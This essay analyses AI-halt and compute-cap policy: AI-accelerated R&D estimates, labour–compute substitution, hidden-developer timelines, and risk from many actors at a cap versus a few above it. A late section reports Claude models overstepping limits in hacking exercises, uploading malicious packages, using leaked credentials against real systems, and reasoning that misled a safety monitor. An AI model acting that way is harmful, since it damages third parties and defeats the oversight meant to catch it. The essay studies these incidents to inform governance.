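Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of that report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was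 low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about what existing models can do.

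If a hidden developer could match this acceleration, it could exceed the frontier much sooner. Cotra reasons that capability depends on both methods and training computation, so for overall progress to double, methods alone must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Methods that had been improving threefold a year would then improve 9-fold to 27-fold a year. With the hundredfold margin used in earlier examples, the time before a hidden run could exceed the frontier would fall from 4.2 years to between 1.4 and 2.1. But Anthropic has an enormous supply of chips for experiments and can use each new model to help build the next, while a developer stuck at the cap might have a capable model and very few chips.

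### Whether AI labor can replace experiments

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If AI can make up for a shortage of it by thinking harder and choosing better experiments, a small hidden project could progress quickly. But if ideas are useless without large tests, extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for chips.

Cotra assumes that labor and experimental computation matter about equally, so that progress in methods grows with the square root of each. AI assistance would then have to multiply researchers' labor by four to nine to make methods improve two to three times as fast. Cotra thinks the required multiplier today may be nearer ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold from internal models.

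In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computation to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research computation^0.45

If AI tripled the labor and computation stayed the same, progress would be 1.8 times as fast. If computation also tripled, progress would be three times as fast. Once this extra computation is counted, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, and Tadepalli concludes that this favors rules restricting computation for research. By the same formula, someone with a hundredth of a leading lab's chips would need 43 times the lab's labor to keep up.

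The formula assumes a particular balance between the two inputs. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure that balance using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data were 27 yearly observations, with estimates of each company's staff, wages, research computation and computing prices. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies replace one input with the other when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits progress.

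Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two measures of computation. Raw computation became much cheaper relative to wages over those years, and companies bought far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that labor and computation are good substitutes. But frontier models were also growing, and a useful experiment may have to grow with them, so the second measure counts near-frontier experiments. The price of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies kept paying for them. This gives an elasticity of about zero, meaning that extra labor achieves nothing without more experiments.

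The table shows how much this matters for a hypothetical hidden project with a hundredth of a leading lab's research computation. It gives the project's research effort as a multiple of the lab's effort before AI assistance, using the weights in Greenblatt's formula. The last column assumes that the lab's methods improve threefold a year, that progress is proportional to effort, and that a training run past the frontier needs 100 times the computation the project can hide.

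| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with the lab's labor | Effort with ten times the lab's labor | Years to exceed the frontier with ten times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 0.41 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| 1 (Greenblatt's formula) | 0.13 | 0.45 | 9.4 |
| 0 (complements) | 0.01 | 0.01 | over 400 |

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable enough to settle the dispute. They had no yearly data on research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in 2024 suggest that research used far more than that. Whitfill and Wu also assume that AI would be no better than people at predicting large runs from small ones. If it were better, each small experiment would be more useful, and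 a shortage of chips would matter less.

The extreme rows are unlikely to describe a real project. An elasticity of zero understates what small developers can do, because some useful ideas need almost no computation to test. An elasticity of 2.58 seems to overstate it, especially for methods whose value appears only in large runs. AI labor also needs chips, so a project short of chips for experiments would struggle to run ten times a leading lab's workforce.

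### How far a frozen model could get

A successful halt would break the feedback loop, because nobody could use better methods to build a more capable model. Only the direct effect of existing methods on new ones would remain, which past studies of software and AI estimate to be below 1. The frozen model could still make research faster than it was without AI, but wouldn't get better at research each year.

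Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR that suggests how such a model might stop finding improvements. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers have been optimizing for years. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, then nearly stopped after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, but their returns fell off much more slowly. One explanation is that an AI system quickly finds the improvements it is capable of finding, and running it again on the same problem achieves little. A more capable model could find more, but a halt would forbid training one.

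The agents' curve comes from a single run on one problem, so the limit may be higher on other problems. People can also work with a frozen model and supply what it lacks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for further training a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered only one task, but a small group with few chips could do this kind of work.

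Models have also become good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model receives a paper's code and data and has to reproduce its results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test fifteen months later. This skill should help followers reach the cap more than it helps anyone exceed it. Models have also improved at choosing what to try next, which is closer to original research. Claude Mythos Preview made better decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the previous year's Claude models.

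Under a fixed compute cap, developers could use each more capable model they legally trained to find better methods, and this loop would continue legally until the authorities lowered the cap. Under MIRI's treaty, a smaller version of the loop might continue through post-training. Someone could use the post-training allowance of 10^23 FLOP specifically to make a model better at AI research, and sixteen H100s running at 40% of full speed could perform that much computation in about six months.

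Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow capability, and their condition for accelerating methods requires only a capability of this kind. AI could rapidly get better at finding training methods without getting better at most other work. Inspectors who tested models only for broad ability could miss this improvement.

### Limits on research and their weak point

MIRI wants to restrict research as well as computation partly because training costs are steadily falling. Scher and colleagues also worry that a single breakthrough could, with little warning, lower those costs by as much as they would normally fall in several years, and that researchers might find a way to build AI without large training runs.

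Under the treaty, developers who trained medium-sized models would have to use methods from an approved list. Inspectors would check this at monitored sites and treat an unfamiliar method as a sign of forbidden research. They would also keep track of the people able to do such research, through interviews, whistleblower programs and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because there are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of such people.

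AI models that do research would undermine that count. The 16 H100-equivalents that anyone could keep unmonitored cost about $500,000 in 2025. Kimi K3 is close to the largest model that would fit on them. At four bits per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, slightly more than 16 H100s can hold, but it would fit on 16 of Nvidia's H200s, which are about as fast and have more memory. At 10% of full speed, 16 H200s could produce about 7,700 tokens a second, enough for roughly 150 copies of the model working at once. A thousand such clusters could run 150,000 copies, more than the number of people MIRI expects inspectors to follow.

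Nobody can interview these copies or restrict their travel, and they are very unlikely to become whistleblowers if their owner has trained them not to. They would leave few of the traces that human projects leave, such as salaries and job changes. The approved list would not cover them either, because it applies to training at monitored sites. Their experiments could also be tiny. For example, sixteen H100s could repeat the tests behind the transformer in under two hours.

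Each copy would be much weaker than the best human researchers, and the copies would tend to miss the same ideas. If the NanoGPT result holds more widely, 150,000 copies of one model might not find much more than 150 would.

Scher and colleagues want a halt to begin before AI can automate AI research. They write that an AI that could substantially do so might find methods efficient enough to make up for the limits on hardware. Governments would then have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be much more invasive. Large hosting companies could watch for customers using models for forbidden research, but that wouldn't affect someone who had already downloaded a model. Lowering the 16-chip limit would reduce the number of copies each owner could run, but it would also bring many more ordinary businesses and universities under inspection.

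METR's findings suggest that this problem already partly exists. Anthropic's models speed up research, though they can't do all of it alone. A later halt would let people keep models that are better at research.

Someone still has to use a new method in a training run, and inspectors could catch it there if the site is declared. But the person who finds the method doesn't need to own enough chips for that run. Someone with 16 H100s could post it anonymously, and a government with 10,000 hidden H100s could try it the same week.

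## Comparing many actors at the cap with a few above it

If a halt held, thousands of people might have a model at the cap and nobody would have one above it. If it partly failed, a company or government might secretly have a stronger one. To judge which group is more dangerous, we have to compare the sum of many small chances of disaster with the sum of a few larger ones.

### State hazard and step hazard

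*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between two sources of danger. State hazard is the risk of living with AI at a given level, and it builds up every month that people use AI at that level. Step hazard is the risk of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

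Actors at the cap contribute to state hazard. An actor who exceeds the cap creates step hazard by doing so, and then adds state hazard at a higher level. A halt that nobody breaks removes step hazard, but state hazard remains for as long as the halt lasts.

In the paper's model, the monthly hazard is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best model, h is state hazard, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and speed is how fast F is rising. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both hazards. During a pause, speed is zero, so only the state hazard h remains.

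Suppose a lab pauses and later resumes the same path. Each month of waiting adds some exposure, w. It also adds an amount of safety knowledge, m, which removes roughly that fraction of the hazard still to come, A. The pause lowers total risk only if

m × A > w

In the paper's scenario, a lab going at full speed has a 75% chance of losing control of its AI within 18 months, which corresponds to A = 1.386. At the start, w is 0.002 a month and m is 0.086, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 of hazard and adds almost none. By month 16, the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent, so a pause adds more hazard than it removes.

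If safety research achieves nothing, m is zero and a pause only adds exposure, unless the lab's computing power keeps growing while it waits. In that case the lab advances faster afterwards and spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. This assumes that a rapid advance is no riskier per step than a slow one, which might be wrong.

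The scenario takes its main numbers from the AI Futures Project's judgments. For instance, m is set so that a year's pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. The model also covers only loss of control, leaving out everyone who might misuse an AI system at the cap.

### A worked comparison

If N actors each have an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is

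1 − (1 − p)^N

If 1,000 actors at the cap each posed a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, their combined risk would be about 1% a year. Two actors above the cap would match that if each posed a yearly risk of about 0.5%, which is 500 times the risk from a single actor at the cap. All these inputs are invented, and the table shows how much the comparison depends on them.

| Actors at the cap | Yearly chance for each | Total for one year | Total for ten years | Yearly chance at which two actors above the cap match the crowd |
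|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.05% each |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 0.5% each |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | 4.9% each |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 39% each |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. A year without a catastrophe would be weak evidence, because such a year has a 99% chance of happening in the second row and a 90% chance in the third.

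Under a halt, there might also be nobody above the cap. If seven AI developers each defected at the rate at which countries have acquired nuclear weapons, about 0.6% a year, the chance of at least one defection would be about 4% a year. A defector would then need a 24% chance of causing a catastrophe to match the danger from a crowd at the cap with a total chance of 1% a year. With 50 developers, the chance of at least one defection would rise to 26% a year, and a defector would need only about a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. Catch-up therefore also increases the danger from actors above the cap, because more developers could defect.

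The formula assumes that actors succeed or fail independently, but their successes may share a cause. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an easy method of attack exists. If it does, each actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it successfully each year. If it doesn't, no actor can succeed. Each actor's average chance is still 1 in 100,000, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 actors succeeds in a given year falls from 1% to 0.63%, because successes are more likely to occur in the same year.

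The number of actors then matters much less. With ten times as many actors, the total rises to 9.5% if they are independent, but only to 1% if they all depend on the same method. However, if the method exists, we should expect about ten successful attacks in the same year. Finding the method first and blocking it would do more good than limiting the number of actors.

Defenses can be shared too. A software fix or a screening system that stops nine attacks in ten would cut the crowd's total from 1% to 0.1%. But once one attacker finds a way around it, others can copy the method. A defense built against models at the cap may also do little against a stronger model.

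### The case for fearing the crowd

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from circulation, and somebody would start destroying cities. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes far better at policing individuals and coordinating states. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

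The argument depends on a small group of people who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom calls them the apocalyptic residual. Threats of punishment don't stop them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. At one in a million, a model with ten million users would reach about ten of them.

An attack that is hard to carry out can still threaten civilization if it does enough damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead use the year to make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years. Having many actors at the cap is therefore most worrying in biology, where a single successful attack could kill billions.

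Bostrom also estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. We don't know whether a new technology would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could be anywhere in a range of several powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers moves only 0.3 of a power of ten along that range, which is a tenth of the range if it spans three powers of ten and a twentieth if it spans six.

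Doubling the number of people with a model at the cap would add only a little risk, while multiplying it by a thousand could cover half the range or more. Releasing a model's weights can turn a handful of holders into millions, so it matters more than a few extra companies at the cap. The model's capabilities may matter more than either.

Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, but one that nobody should confidently dismiss. Much of the controversy concerns the remedy. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones, and calculates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of the world's GDP. A reader of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of the hypothesis, objects that people often misread this passage, and says Bostrom thinks mass surveillance would be necessary only if a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions.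 Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, but warns against inferring that they are minor.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" also gives reasons to fear a few actors above the cap. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to do something devastating, or its inventors might cause a disaster by accident. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one ingredient would not contribute to the reaction. A developer training a model beyond the frontier could make a similar mistake.

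### Well-meaning actors

Some of the risk from having many actors comes from those with good intentions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates the action's value, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, a single over-optimistic member is enough to cause the harm.

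The problem resembles the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder thought the item was worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each member then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action to be good. The chance that at least one acts is about 50% with four members and 70% with seven, the number of developers that had reached GPT-5's level by May 2026.

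This describes a decision to break a halt better than it describes terrorism. A developer might sincerely believe that a stronger model would cure diseases or protect the country from a rival. The more developers there are near the cap, the more likely one of them is to reach that conclusion and act on it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to a vote or an existing law. A halt would be such a law. But the curse can also prevent a halt from starting. If every country has to ratify a treaty before it takes effect, the country with the lowest opinion of the treaty can block it, even when it would be good for everyone.

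The history of unilateral action complicates the argument. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may simply be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been so deferential to authority that some extra boldness helped.

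That record is a weak guide to AI above the cap. Ellsberg's leak could not have ended civilization, and many good unilateral decisions would not make up for one that did. A better objection is that developers' errors are correlated. Developers read the same research and test models in similar ways, so an eighth developer adds less risk than the formula implies. If they all made exactly the same error, the chance would stay at 16% however many developers there were.

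### The case for fearing the few

Barnett argues for stopping dangerous models at the training step, because training one is so hard to undo. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can directly cause a catastrophe or substantially help someone build another model that can, or if people could modify it to do either.

This definition is broad. Barnett assumes that it excludes existing models, but they already speed up AI research, and it isn't clear how much help would count as substantial. If a halt began late enough for models at the cap to meet the definition, many actors would already have what Barnett wants to prevent anyone from building.

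A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Training Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would keep a single H100 busy for nearly a century at full speed, and developers want to finish training within months. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so generating a million tokens with K2 takes 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP, or about a minute of one H100's time. Running K2 still requires several chips, because its parameters don't fit in one chip's memory.

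Inspectors therefore have a much better chance of catching a forbidden model during training than afterward. If they find it only after training, ordering its owner to delete it doesn't solve the problem. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies, because developers run the model on many chips at once and regularly save its progress. Even an owner who had deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to other governments, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

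The weights could also spread. If only a few people have them, the authorities may be able to stop further sharing, though they could never be sure they had. A model that could find computing power and copy itself without human help would be even harder to contain. According to a RAND report that Barnett cites, even shutting down the internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses might fail.

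In the worked example, suppose someone steals a model from one of the two actors above the cap and 1,000 people obtain it. If it makes each of them ten times as dangerous, their combined risk rises from 1% to 9.5% a year and stays there.

Barnett's classification of setbacks reflects this difference. Governments could reverse a refusal to allow inspections or regain control of subverted monitoring systems. Losing track of existing chips would be difficult to reverse, and training or releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse.

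Actors above the cap might also cause greater harm. The worked example treats all catastrophes as equal, but an attack that just met Bostrom's threshold would kill 15% of humanity, whereas Barnett is concerned partly with extinction. If catastrophes caused by the crowd killed 15% of humanity and those caused by actors above the cap killed everyone, two actors above the cap would each need only about a 0.075% chance of causing a catastrophe, instead of 0.5%, to match the crowd's expected deaths.

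A violation might not always spread. A government that secretly built a stronger model would want to keep the advantage and the secret, so it would guard the weights closely. Some dangerous abilities might also appear only when a model works on a problem for a very long time. Barnett notes that running a model that long could take a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

Barnett gives no probabilities, so the paper can't show that the few actors above the cap are more likely to cause a catastrophe than the many at it. It does show why governments might prioritize preventing a violation even if the many posed a somewhat higher yearly risk, because governments can respond to most misuse at the cap as it happens. That argument is weaker for an engineered pandemic, which would also be hard to reverse.

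### Indirect evidence from models at the frontier

We can't study a model above the frontier before someone builds it. The closest substitute is studying what happened when a company moved the frontier and got something it didn't expect.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and fifteen outside machines installed it. The model then used a password or key leaked by one of those machines to get into a security company's database.

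During the incident, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation and clearly recognized about 1% of the pieces of evidence it saw as coming from real systems. When Anthropic showed the same pieces one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% to come from real systems. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm but didn't significantly change its actions. It abandoned its approach only when a message stated outright that the target was real.

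This is fairly good evidence of step hazard. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. One of its monitoring systems would also have missed the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to judge that nothing real was at stake.

The evidence doesn't show that danger rises steadily with capability. Anthropic simulated the exercise and counted how often each model took at least one severely harmful action.

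| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable model that Anthropic compared, yet it did far better than Mythos 5. A training decision probably explains part of the difference. Anthropic had removed some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls the removal a mistake. The test deliberately tries to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions. The models also believed, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

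These incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence. Each model was trying to complete its assigned exercise. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, coordinate with other copies or pursue a separate goal, and some of the models tried to stop. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though METR has agreed to investigate independently. The incidents make it more plausible that a developer above the cap would be surprised by its own model, but we can't infer from them how bad the surprise would be.

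They are also evidence about the many actors at the cap, because the models were running without their usual safeguards, as downloaded models often could. A bad connection wasn't necessary either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after AISI deliberately gave it access.

In one of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the same exercise four times and each time attacked the same real company, whose name nearly matched the fictional target's. A thousand copies of a model at the cap could all make the same mistake, so the risks they pose would not be independent.

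### The alternative to a halt

Many actors would reach today's frontier even without a halt. They would get there about as soon as under a halt and then go on to the next level, though defenders would keep their head start.

Suppose 1,000 actors have the same model, with or without a halt. Under a halt, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Without a halt, the risk from each actor doubles every year as the models improve, but the defenders' head start halves it.

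| Year | Risk that year, halt | Risk that year, no halt | Total so far, halt | Total so far, no halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 1% | 2% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 4.9% | 14% |

With these numbers, a halt makes the crowd more dangerous for the first year and safer from the third year on. This result depends on danger continuing to double. If defenses improved as fast as the models, the risk without a halt would stay at 0.5% a year, and a halt would double the risk from the crowd. The only reason to halt would then be the risk from the few actors above the cap. But if defenders used a halt to halve the crowd's risk every year, the crowd's total risk would stay below 2%, however long the halt lasted.

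The risk from a few actors above the cap should also be compared with the risk without a halt, when going beyond the frontier is legal and several companies do it repeatedly. If seven developers each took one step a year with a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 3.4% a year. Under a halt with a 4% yearly chance of one secret violation, the violator's step would need about an 85% chance of catastrophe to create the same yearly risk.

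A secret step would probably be more dangerous than an open one, because outside testers couldn't examine the model and employees would find it harder to raise concerns. But in this example, a secret step would have to be nearly 170 times as dangerous as an open one to cancel out the benefit.

A halt that eventually ends must also satisfy m × A > w to be worthwhile. Here m is the share of the later hazard that safety research removes each year, A is the cumulative hazard after the halt, and w is the annual hazard of waiting, which includes the risk from all the actors at the cap. Suppose A is 0.2, which is about an 18% chance of catastrophe. If the actors at the cap pose a risk of 1% a year, the halt is worthwhile as long as safety research removes at least 5% of the later hazard each year. If they pose a risk of nearly 10% a year, safety research has to remove almost 40% a year.
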